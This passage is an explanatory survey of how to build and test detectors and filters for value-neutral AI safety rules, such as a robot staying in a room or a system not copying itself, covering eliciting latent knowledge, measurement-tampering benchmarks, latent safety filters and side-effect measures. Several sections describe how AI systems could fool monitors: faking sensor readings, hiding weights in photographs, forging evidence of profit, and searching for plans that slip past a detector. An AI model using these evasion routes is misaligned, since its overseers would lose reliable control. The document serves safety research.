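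For a prohibition, this means the predicate check returns "holds", "broken" or "no counterpart", and the filter treats the last two alike. A system built this way stops whenever an update leaves one of the rule's terms without a counterpart, which is safe but disruptive if the engineers retrain the model every week. Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this tradeoff. When they used thermal images during training and then left the robot with only the colour camera, it overheated the wax less often but became more cautious in general.

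Engineers can also test directly whether a term in the rule still refers to its object. After each update, they would place a known copy of the system on an isolated machine and check that the predicate reports it. If the term no longer refers to such copies, the predicate will miss the planted one. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since it only shows that the new model can still recognise copies like the planted one.

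## Training a detector for the concept and testing it

When engineers can't find a variable for "in this room" among a model's internal numbers, they can train a detector to recognise it from examples. First they collect situations in which people are sure of the answer, such as a robot parked in the middle of the floor or far down the corridor, and label each one. They run the world model on every situation and record its internal state z, the numbers from which it computes its predictions. Then they train a small network D to give a high score when the label is "in the room" and a low score when it isn't. D takes the place of a written definition, so the set of permitted states becomes

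R = {z : D(z) ≥ c},

where c is a threshold that the engineers choose. Before the robot acts, the world model predicts the states its plan leads to, and a filter blocks the plan if any of them falls outside R.

Testing the detector is harder than training it. Engineers usually hold back some of the labelled cases and check the detector's answers on them, but this only shows that it works on cases people can easily label. The rule matters most in cases like a robot covering the camera or a system hiding its weights in an encrypted file, which nobody can label just by looking.

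### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how a detector could fail on those cases even if every label it learned from was correct. In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, which it operates in ways too complicated for people to follow. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the vault camera's images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to human judges.

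Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others might let a thief take it while the camera shows a fake, and the predicted video would look just as good. But the predictor could only predict that video correctly by computing that the camera would show a fake, so its internal state should contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and his co-authors want to extract this information with a *reporter*, a component trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. The detector D is a reporter that answers only one question.

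People can label only the scenes they understand, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond's position and reports it. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether the point with the diamond lies inside the vault. This is the translation τ that the pointers problem calls for. A *human simulator* takes the predicted video instead and works out what a person would say after watching it. For the room rule, the two compare like this:

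| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it from the video? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the room, camera working | In the room | In the room | Yes |
| Robot in the corridor, camera working | Not in the room | Not in the room | Yes |
| Robot in the corridor, camera showing an old recording | Not in the room | In the room | No |

Both reporters fit the training labels perfectly, so training on those labels doesn't favor the translator. If people mislabel a few scenes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it reproduces their mistakes.

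None of this requires a value judgment, such as whether theft is bad. Christiano and colleagues point out that whether a camera shows what is really happening is a fairly plain question about the outside world, and they consider only answers that are clearly wrong. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Value-neutral rules need that mapping too.

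### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

An obvious way to get better labels is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene, since that person knows what they did. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would then make mistakes in training. But a reporter could avoid those mistakes by imitating an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would fail later, when the system used a trick that no person could think of, perhaps one that exploits an undiscovered physical effect in the camera's transistors. AI assistants could teach people about such effects, but Christiano and colleagues worry that this might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

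Another repair is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator must model how people reason about everything they see, while a direct translator for a single question needs only the few concepts in that question. This should favour narrow rules, and Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for each question. But they warn that the penalty could backfire with a very large predictor, because the translation gets longer the more the predictor's internal workings differ from human concepts, while the human simulator stays the same size. They are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and they leave this as an open possibility.

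Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can imagine one case that defeats it, because they want a method that keeps working as systems become much more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show how a detector could fail, but not how often detectors on real networks do.

### Probes on models that answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran an early test of this with models that give wrong answers on cue. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the question contains the name Alice, but makes a particular mistake when the name is Bob. For instance, in the addition questions it accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

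The researchers then trained *probes*, which are small detectors that take a network's internal numbers as input. They trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The right answer and the model's answer differ for Bob but are the same for Alice, so a probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to follow either.

A probe's score (AUROC) is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Probes trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of the gap.

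So the probes behaved more like translators than like copies of the model's output, at least in the network's middle layers. In later layers, closer to the output, they sometimes followed Bob. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild. Most of the fine-tuning made only small changes to the models, and when the researchers retrained all the weights, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap instead of 76%. The "hard" questions also had known answers, which the researchers needed to score the probes. A probe that misorders about one pair in five is far too unreliable to be the only check on whether a plan may go ahead.

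Mallen and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, which doesn't look for the true answer. It learns what the model's internal state normally looks like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. A filter could use this method to block any plan that the model processes in an unfamiliar way, without having a concept of a copy. But harmless plans can be unfamiliar too, so a system that does new kinds of work would often trigger the filter.

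More recent work looks for knowledge that a model's answers conceal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In every setting, the best method they tried for uncovering the secret was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it, which requires no access to the model's internal state. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's state, in place of an external detector. *MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, then uses causal tests to check that they aren't merely correlated with it. It reportedly identifies the knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

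These methods may help an auditor, who can follow up a suspicion by other means. A filter has to decide at once, and with a success rate of 78.3% it would miss the right answer in more than a fifth of such cases. The figure also doesn't measure how often the method finds "knowledge" that isn't there.

### When the measurements are fake

Bob's mistakes are easy to describe, and nobody designed them to fool an observer, but the system that guards the diamond might produce a scene in which every sensor wrongly indicates that the diamond is there. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a version of this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Their vault is a Python list containing a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one program, the protector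 rewrites the code behind the shine and description measurements, and the robber then takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements, then try to turn it into a detector for the diamond itself. For this second step, they use trusted answers only for programs built from 29 simple kinds of action, none of which can fake all three measurements. The test programs also include 76 harder kinds of action. The detector has to score real diamonds higher than fakes.

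One of the more successful methods uses failed attempts at faking. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered, so the researchers train a probe to recognise programs with inconsistent measurements. They hope it will also recognise programs in which the interference succeeded completely. On the vault programs, this and three other methods beat the simple baselines. The four methods fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers according to the paper's main text, but came close according to its summary table.

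Results on the three other datasets were weaker. One contains stories in which an AI is told to earn a certain profit and sometimes forges the bank's website instead. Detectors trained only on the trusted stories could do worse than guessing, giving higher scores to forgeries than to real profits. Roger and colleagues infer that some feature separates the two, but in the opposite direction from what the trusted examples suggest. In another dataset, the detector had to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests. That question is value-free, yet no method closed much of the gap to a detector trained on the true answers.

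### Robots that learn what "unsafe" looks like

Robotics researchers already put trained detectors inside working filters. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Nobody knows how to write that rule in coordinates, but people can easily see a spill, so people labelled images by hand and a small network learned to recognise spills from the world model's internal state.

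Recognising a spill isn't enough, because by then it is too late to prevent it. The filter also needs to know when a spill has become unavoidable. Let ℓ(z) be the detector's score, positive for safe states and negative for violations. The filter then learns a second score

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V is the lowest score the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, either the violation has already happened or the robot can no longer avoid it. The barrier function h does the same for a robot braking near a wall, but an engineer derived h from the braking distance, while V comes from training inside the model's own predictions. In a simulated task with toy blocks, the detector flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. V was already negative at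 step 14, when they began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where they could compute the exact answer. The filter used images and the car's heading, and kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting points. A learned filter that received the car's true position kept it safe from 246. With the bag of sweets, they tested a controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which fits a drop from 11 of 15 runs to 4. Most of the remaining spills were small.

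They add that any assurance holds only relative to the data used to build the world model and the detector. When they trained a model on a car that never turned right, the filter treated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This error only makes the filter too cautious. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the training data never showed a robot entering the forbidden region, and the model predicted that a robot there would teleport to a safe place. Something similar could happen with the room rule if every training image came from inside the room. The model might predict that a robot driving through the door ends up back by the window, and even a perfect detector would classify that predicted state as safe.

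*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. At each step, the filter compares the state the model predicted with the one it infers from the new image. It then evaluates the next action using the worst state within a margin based on the size of recent errors. The filter becomes more cautious only after predictions start to go wrong, so if the first bad prediction is about the door, the robot may already be in the corridor by the time the filter reacts.

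*AnySafe* (2025) lets people specify what to avoid while the robot is running. The filter classifies a state as a failure if the model's internal representation of it is similar enough to that of the specified example. Someone could then show the robot a picture of the corridor instead of training a new detector. People still have to make some judgement about which places count as the corridor to calibrate the threshold for "similar enough", and the similarity measure depends on how the model represents those places.

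### The price of never missing a violation

The best kind of detector for a prohibition is a *conservative* one, which never labels an unsafe action safe but may label a safe action unsafe. A detector that labels every action unsafe meets this definition but is useless, so the question is how many safe actions a filter must block to avoid allowing any unsafe ones.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They sort recorded actions into groups with similar internal states and similar commands, then count the safe actions whose group also contains an unsafe one. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions are in such groups, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 300 to catch every recorded violation. They call the share of safe actions in such groups, here 30%, the *overlap*.

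A trained detector can make finer distinctions within a group. But if a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same internal state, no detector that works from that state can separate them. The camera may never have recorded the difference, or the model may have discarded it because it didn't help with prediction. A second network that looks at the original image can recover the information only if the model discarded it.

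Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a task in which a robot had to get past obstacles. One used the safety labels to train a detector on top of an unchanged world model. Another also used them to help train the world model, and the third used them to train a separate network beside it. The separate network had the lowest overlap, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions. It also needs more teaching from people, because it learns its whole representation from their labels, whereas labels added to an unchanged world model only pick out something the model has already learned. The task covers only one kind of hazard, which is too little evidence to conclude that world models generally lack the concepts that neutral rules need.

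Their filters also come with a statistical bound on the probability that an unsafe action passes. The engineers set aside n unsafe actions, score each one with the detector, and choose the threshold so that a new unsafe action passes with probability at most δ. Reaching a δ of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples. For the copying rule, people would need to collect at least 999 plans that they know lead to a copy. The bound also assumes that new violations come from the same distribution as the ones set aside. If the collected plans all copy files in the open, the bound doesn't cover a plan that hides the weights inside a photograph.

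### A proof with a neural network inside it

Engineers can also use a detector in a formal proof, as in the level 4 specifications of Dalrymple and colleagues. In 2022, Xie, Kersting and Neider introduced a method for this called neuro-symbolic verification. Their example is the rule that a self-driving car must stop at a stop sign. Ordinary verification tools can't check this, because no one can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a stop sign. So they let a second network, g, define the term. If f is the network that drives the car, a simple version of the rule is

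for every image x: if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "brake".

Existing tools can search for an image that breaks this rule. If they prove that none exists, the rule holds for all possible images, including ones nobody has photographed.

The proof shows only that the car brakes whenever *g* detects a stop sign. Suppose *g* recognises 990 of 1,000 photographs of real signs. The proof covers the car's behaviour in those 990 cases but not in the other 10. The formal rule also requires the car to brake at random noise if *g* classifies the noise as a stop sign. If *f* and *g* learned from the same photographs, snow on a sign may mislead both, so that the car drives past the sign without violating the rule.

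A proof about the filter for the room rule would similarly show that, for every predicted state z, the filter blocks the plan if D(z) is below the threshold. This is easy to prove because the engineers built the filter to do it. The proof doesn't show that D or the world model that supplied z is accurate. Another network could check D, but someone would have to decide its labels too. Still, the proof rules out some failures, such as a software bug that ignores D's output, and auditors can look for the rest in D and the world model.

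### How search defeats a small error rate

Suppose a detector passes 95% of the plans that obey the room rule and 0.1% of those that break it. If a planner has 100,000 plans to choose from, of which 90,000 obey the rule and 10,000 break it, the detector will pass 85,500 good plans and about 10 bad ones. If the planner chose among these at random, it would break the rule about once in 8,550 times.

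But planners choose the plan with the highest score. If the robot's job is to deliver parcels and the shortest route runs down the corridor, plans that leave the room will tend to score best. The filter removes 9,990 of them, and the planner then picks the best plan left, which is probably one of the 10 the filter missed. The robot could leave the room nearly every time, even though the detector catches 99.9% of violations. This can happen without any goal of escaping, because faster deliveries score higher.

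The same arithmetic applies to a planner that keeps proposing plans until one passes. If each violating plan has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Violating plans tried | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If a detector's errors were independent, making it ten times as good would only make the planner try ten times as many plans, which may take software a few seconds. Real errors are not independent, so the ten plans that get through may all rely on the same gap, such as holding a photograph of the room in front of the camera. In that case, the detector blocks every plan until the planner finds this trick, which will then keep working.

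The statistical bound doesn't help here, because the planner selects plans for passing the detector, and the calibration examples were not selected that way. The bound helps more if the planner gets only one try. In the filters that Nakamura and Mootz and their colleagues built, a refused action triggers a backup controller instead of a request for another plan. But the filter for the bag of sweets checked an action 15 times a second, so a controller that kept proposing violations would make 1,000 attempts in just over a minute.

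Search also exploits errors in the world model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a warehouse delivery agent that trained mostly in the main corridor. The model predicts that a rarely visited shortcut is fast and safe, so the agent picks it, but the model's training data did not include the forklifts there. The paper proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified, which blocks plans for lack of evidence even if the detector has found nothing wrong.

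### Signs that a detector tracks appearances

A detector that tracks how things look can score as well on ordinary cases as one that tracks the fact, so engineers have to create cases where appearance and fact differ. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical camera images. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator must give the same answer in both. For the room rule, engineers could show the camera a recording of the robot in the room while someone pushes the robot into the corridor. If D's score doesn't change, D is probably following the video. The world model needs some other evidence of the move, such as the wheels turning, or no detector could pass.

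The reverse test changes the appearance while keeping the fact the same. If the lights are off or the carpet is new, the robot is still in the room, so the score should stay about the same. Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter kept working with differently coloured bags and backgrounds. This is a good sign, though changing a bag's colour is a fairly small change.

Labellers' mistakes can also help show what D has learned. Suppose a mirror in the corridor makes the robot look as if it were in the room, and several labellers fall for it. If D makes the same mistake on new scenes with mirrors, it has probably learned to predict the labellers. Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. A reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering is reporting what a person would notice, although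 they expect that a capable enough reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent.

A human simulator needs only the predicted video from the predictor, so engineers can easily check D by training a second detector on the predicted images alone. If the second detector gives the same answers as D in every test, including the same wrong ones, then D's access to the model's internal state has apparently added nothing.

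A different sensor can also expose the problem. In the experiment with the pan of wax, Kim and colleagues compared the model trained on colour images with the one that also had thermal images. The two usually agreed about whether the wax would overheat, but when they disagreed, the colour-only model was right about 6.5% of the time. The wax had often visibly melted by the time it got too hot, so a colour-only detector could do quite well by recognising melted wax.

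## Deciding cases the rule's authors did not foresee

Testing a detector with different sensors assumes that there is a right answer to find. If the robot is in the corridor, it is there even when a recording hides it. In other cases, nobody has yet decided what the right answer is. Suppose the robot stays in the room and drives a second machine along the corridor by radio, or an AI system retrains its own weights on medical records and runs the new version on another company's server. Engineers may know every physical fact about these cases and still disagree about whether the robot has left the room or the system has copied itself.

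In an unforeseen case, a person or a system has to decide whether the rule's concept applies. If that decision requires knowing what people care about, an initially neutral rule comes to depend on values, and a detector trained only on factual labels may have no way to learn them.

### A detector that enlarges its own training set

A 2022 write-up on the AI Alignment Forum turned this worry into an argument, in response to the Alignment Research Center's request for feedback on eliciting latent knowledge. It supposed that somebody had solved that problem and so had an automatic method that takes a predictive model and a set of labelled cases and produces a reporter for one question, such as "Is the robot in the room?"

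Let C be a set of cases in which the question has an objective answer. Let E₀ be the easy cases within C, which people can recognise as easy and label without error. The method must produce a reporter with two properties:

- It is *conservative*, so its "yes" is never wrong.
- It is *helpful*, so it answers "yes" in at least one case outside E₀.

Each property is trivial to satisfy alone. For example, a reporter that answers at random will eventually say "yes" outside E₀. If a reporter has both properties, its "yes" outside E₀ must be correct, so people can add that case to the labelled set even though none of them could have labelled it themselves.

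They now have a larger set, E₁, and can run the method again, perhaps with a new predictive model that uses different sensors. The next reporter has to output "yes" in at least one case outside E₁, which gives E₂, and so on. The combined detector outputs "yes" if any of its reporters does. Since no reporter ever outputs a false "yes", the combined detector never does either. For the room rule, E₀ might contain robots on an open floor in good light. The first round might add a robot behind a cupboard, the next a robot in the dark, and a much later one a disassembled robot stored on a shelf.

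If the method succeeds whenever a true "yes" remains outside the labelled set, the process can stop only when none remains. The detector then answers every case in C correctly. A few thousand labels about robots on open floors would have produced a detector that is never wrong about what counts as being in a room.

The write-up doesn't prove that the process reaches this limit. With finitely many cases it must, because each round adds at least one, but with infinitely many it could go on forever and leave most of C unlabeled. The argument also assumes that engineers can always find another predictive model whose internal computation makes some new case easy to label, and without such a model the labeling stops.

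### Where the values would have come from

The write-up uses a paragliding event to show what is strange about this limit. The organisers had separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. Organisers worried about liability would have put the visitor with the unlicensed pilots, while organisers worried about crashes might have chosen the licensed group. Both ways of extending the distinction fit the facts, and people choose between them according to their goals. A detector that was right about every such case would need information about those goals, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where that information would have come from.

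A commenter defending the write-up's argument added an example about mirror images. Many molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms, and a body can usually use only one of them. In the example, a plan for robotic surgery turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would all work, but it would starve because no food on Earth could sustain it. An owner who had never heard of handed molecules would call the dog healthy, and even an autopsy might reveal nothing wrong. If a plan mirror-imaged the diamond in the vault, nobody would mind. A detector that had learned to ignore changes of position and orientation would need some basis for ignoring reflection in the diamond's case but not in the dog's. According to the commenter, the difference is that reflection preserves everything people value in a diamond.

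The example is less damaging to neutral rules than it seems. Chemistry explains why the mirror-imaged dog starves, and a good world model could predict it. The example involves values because the question was whether the dog is *healthy*, which is an evaluative word much like "poison". If the question is whether the dog is in the room, the answer is yes, just as the diamond is in the vault. But an owner who asks where the dog is probably also wants it back alive, so a correct answer to the literal question would mislead her.

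The write-up claims no formal impossibility result, although the researchers were looking for one. They found no contradiction in the idea of an all-knowing detector. They believe no automatic method can offer both guarantees from a finite set of easy cases, but they say either half of their reasoning could be mistaken. Even if they are right, engineers could train detectors without a guarantee, or study a model piece by piece until they understood it themselves.

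### A retrained descendant and a remote-controlled machine

The same test applies to the two cases at the start of this section. In each, the facts stay the same and only the reason for the rule changes.

| New case | Why people wanted the rule | Does the case break it? |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained descendant that can no longer write software runs on an outside server | To stop a hacking ability from spreading | No |
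| The same | To protect the company's investment in the weights | Yes |
| The same | To let operators switch off everything the system starts | Yes |
| The robot stays in the room and drives a clean machine along the corridor | To contain an infection | No |
| The same | To keep moving machinery away from people in the corridor | Yes |
| The same | To keep a heavy robot off a weak floor | No |

Neither the word "copy" nor the earlier draft of the copying rule settles the first case. The draft covered weights derived by compression or by training on the system's outputs, but not those produced by retraining the system's own weights (*fine-tuning*). Its author can add "or by further training", and the rule will then cover the descendant whatever its purpose. The next case might be a model whose weights are the average of the system's and an unrelated model's, or a descendant retrained so much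 that none of the original's behaviour remains.

Each amendment puts some of the author's reasons into the rule, but the detector can apply the new wording without learning those reasons. So the values can stay with the people who draft the rule, as davidad proposed, provided someone notices the new case and has time to decide it before the system acts.

### Letting the detector answer "ambiguous"

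Several readers of the write-up thought its puzzle had an easy solution. One pointed out that not every case needs a true answer. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some hard but clear ones, and say "ambiguous" to the rest. A planner that looks for plans with a clear "yes" could then keep the diamond safe without anyone deciding whether a diamond that has been taken apart and reassembled is still the same diamond. Similarly, people who want to be sure that nobody is burning in a volcano can aim for a world where the volcano is plainly empty, without classifying every possible arrangement of molecules as a person or not.

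Avoiding unclear cases works well for the room rule. A robot bringing medicine to a bedside can cross the open floor without a ruling on radio-controlled machines. Avoidance works less well when the task is new. An AI system that manages a company's models will encounter retrained and merged descendants every day, and it can't always find a plan that avoids them.

Another reader objected that the argument changes its subject midway. At the start, C contains only cases with objective answers, which excludes a diamond ground to dust. By the end, the detector is supposedly deciding cases like the foreign pilot's, where the answer depends on what people want. If C includes such cases, the assumption that engineers can always find a helpful model claims far more, and there was already good reason to doubt it. If C excludes them, the detector may reach its limit without learning anything about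 values. This is probably the best objection, because it explains how a premise that looked harmless led to such a strange result.

Somebody also has to decide which cases belong in C. One reader suggested having the detector flag cases that are unlike its training data. In the easy set, every pilot had either both a licence and experience or neither, so the detector could give no verdict on a pilot who had only one. But if all the licensed pilots in the set were called John or Sarah, it would also have to treat an experienced, licensed pilot called Kelly as normal. The reader thought this might be practical if some concepts are more natural than others.

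The write-up had already addressed such replies. To stop at the right place, a detector has to recognise when understanding an event would make people revise their concepts. People revise a concept mainly when it no longer serves their goals, so the detector must already contain a good deal of information about those goals. Programmers could list mirror images among the things the detector must not judge, but, as the commenter with the dog example pointed out, another case would then cause the same problem.

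This answer is convincing if the detector has to stop at exactly the right place, but a detector for a safety rule is allowed to stop too early. One critic suggested that extrapolation is definitely safe within some region around the training examples, which includes at least their logical consequences, and that a detector could stay inside that region. However, every situation is new in some respect. For example, a clock in the room may show a time that no training image showed. A detector that stops at any novelty will never answer, so somebody has to choose which novelties it should ignore, and each of these choices could be wrong.

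### Boundaries that anyone could recognise

Another way to keep values out of safety rules is to build the rules from concepts that any observer could apply without knowing what people want. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes one such concept, the boundary of a living system, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the state of the world into four parts: the inside of the system (V, for "viscera"), the *active boundary* (A) through which it acts, the *passive boundary* (P) through which it perceives, and the environment (E). For a person, A would include the muscles and P the eyes and ears. The boundary is intact when the outside affects the inside only through P, and the inside affects the outside only through A.

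Critch measures how badly this fails with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. The *infiltration* at time t is

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

*Infiltration* is how much information the environment's present state gives about the system's interior and actions a moment later, beyond what the system's own present state, including its perceptions, already gives. *Exfiltration* measures the flow of information in the other direction. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of a woman's sight, and a brain implant makes her raise her left or right hand to match. The infiltration is one bit per toss. If she can see the coin and chooses to match it, the infiltration is zero, because her perception already contains the result.

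Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms that open up to each other to exchange DNA. Each does so by its own decision rule, so neither violates the other's boundary. He calls protecting boundaries a preference, though a special one with a relatively objective meaning, and speculates that many kinds of living system would tend to settle on it as a norm.

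The concept of a boundary is attractive for the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which depends on there being a few understandable features that would rule out catastrophe. Davidad has described a "night watchman", an AI system that would protect every citizen's boundary and do little else. He accepts that such a system probably couldn't prevent every cancer death, because the disease develops inside the boundary and treatment would have to cross it. The system could still protect people from violence and pandemics.

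Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it, which would let a surgeon operate on a patient who consents, because she has opened her own boundary. An unconscious patient can't consent, so the surgeon has to judge what she would have wanted, which depends on her values. A critic of davidad's approach raises a different problem, dependence, by imagining an AI system that takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it and then stops maintaining it. People starve, although nobody has crossed a boundary. A defender replied that the system would have broken a promise, which amounts to theft, but a measure of infiltration does not detect broken promises.

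The formula also does not count deception as a violation. A lie reaches its victim through her eyes and ears, which are part of P, so it adds nothing to the infiltration. To rule out lies, someone would have to say which perceptions are fair, and davidad's critic had already asked how to do that without specifying human values.

Researchers also dispute whether the mathematics can find boundaries at all. Critch's definition is a version of the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates two other sets statistically. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* gives an argument by Sam Eisenstat that such blankets can't represent the boundaries of agents. A blanket is a fixed set of variables in a model. If the variables describe small regions of space and a grasshopper may hop left or right, no fixed set of regions surrounds it in both cases. According to a later note on the post, the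 argument relied on an unnecessarily strong assumption about how blankets relate to cause and effect, so it doesn't rule out every version. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* criticises a related theory in biology for confusing a tool for statistical inference with a physical boundary between an agent and its surroundings. If the blanket depends partly on the model, whoever chooses the model helps decide where a person's boundary lies.

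For the remote-controlled machine, the robot could be treated as the living system and the corridor as its environment. The radio's signals then count as exfiltration, which breaks the rule, unless the radio is part of the robot's active boundary as an approved outlet, like the wheels. The formula gives a precise answer only after the designer has decided whether the radio is an approved outlet, which was the original question.

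### Measuring side effects without saying which ones matter

Side-effect measures try to express the instruction to minimise all side effects as a formula. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact the agent didn't need for its objective, such as breaking a vase it could have walked around. She said this research pursues a minimal form of value alignment, because a general idea like "low impact" may be easier to capture than everything people want.

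Her own measure, *relative reachability*, compares what the agent could still bring about after acting with what it could have brought about after doing nothing. Let x be the state after the agent acts and b the state if it had done nothing. Let R(x, s) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to get from x to s and γ is a number slightly below 1. If s is out of reach, R is zero. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

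max{0, R(b, s) − R(x, s)}.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and s is the starting state, with the vase on the table. An agent that does nothing stays in s, so R(b, s) is 1. If it breaks the vase and would need 20 steps to mend it and return to s, R(x, s) is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and s contributes 0.88 to the sum. If nobody can mend the vase, s contributes 1.

In one of Krakovna's test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it. An agent that only tried to keep as many states reachable as possible would push the sushi off the belt, because eating it removes options. If the agent's effects are instead compared with what would happen if it did nothing, it receives no penalty for letting the person eat, because those options would be lost anyway. Krakovna pointed out that "doing nothing" is easy to define in a toy world and much harder in the real one. For a robot holding a door open,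 doing nothing could mean standing still or letting go.

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, objects that no such measure can work without human preferences. He imagines a robot whose quickest route runs through a shallow pool. On the way, it would kick a bucket of water at the edge into the pool. If people care only how much water the bucket holds, the robot can refill it from the pool. If somebody has balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring that balance takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, nothing can restore it. The robot's action is the same in each case, so whether it is reversible depends only on what people care about.

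Alex Turner, who developed a related measure called attainable utility preservation, replied that this misreads his aim. His measure tracks changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Its purpose is to stop the agent from taking power away from people, which doesn't require knowing what the water means to anyone. He saw no real risk in a robot that always leaves the bucket alone. Armstrong answered that a robot must sometimes kick the bucket of water, because nearly every action does irreparable harm by the standards of *some* possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such harm could do nothing.

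Another commenter thought the measure could distinguish some buckets without learning any preferences. An expensive mixture of salts is hard to recreate for almost any goal that uses it, so spilling it would bring a larger penalty than spilling a cheap one. This seems right for the industrial water but fails for the husband's bath, because hardly any randomly selected goal would treat those particular molecules as special.

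Krakovna agreed with Armstrong's main point but defended the research. She suggested reducing the penalty's weight when the task is urgent, such as when there is a fire at the far end of the pool, and giving more weight to states that matter to people. An agent might infer some of those weights from how people have already arranged their surroundings. Armstrong agreed, and said that low impact depends on some but not all human preferences, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

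In the AXRP interview, Krakovna agreed with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, that a measure which ignores values probably can't be useful. Shah claims that no measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the system do useful work, though he says he hasn't proved it. Turner's dispute with Armstrong fits this claim fairly well, because Turner's robot avoids the difficult judgement by leaving the bucket alone, and Armstrong thinks a robot that always did so would be useless.

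Side-effect measures are a poor substitute for the two example rules. A robot that enters the corridor can leave again, so relative reachability, one such measure, would hardly penalise it. The measure would heavily penalise an escaped copy that nobody could delete, but only lightly penalise one that the system could easily delete, even if the system had no intention of doing so.

### Conservative concepts

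A more practical compromise is to draw the concept as tightly as possible around the cases people have approved. Alignment researchers call the result a *conservative concept*. If the approved robot positions run up to 5.5 m from the back wall and the forbidden ones start at 6.5 m, an ordinary classifier would put the boundary somewhere between them, perhaps at 6 m. A conservative concept ends at 5.5 m, and the robot may not go further until somebody has looked at the case.

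The same can apply to measurements other than position. Suppose the robot sent between 0 and 20 radio messages an hour in all the approved examples. A robot steering a second machine sends thousands, so the filter stops it, even though nobody foresaw remote control or asked whether it counts as leaving. The filter also stops a robot uploading a long error report, but it stops neither robot if the engineers never recorded radio traffic.

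The copying rule has to define "no copy exists" narrowly, and therefore "copy" very broadly. Any unfamiliar program that the system starts on an outside machine counts as a possible copy until someone clears it. By default, this forbids the retrained descendant and many harmless scripts.

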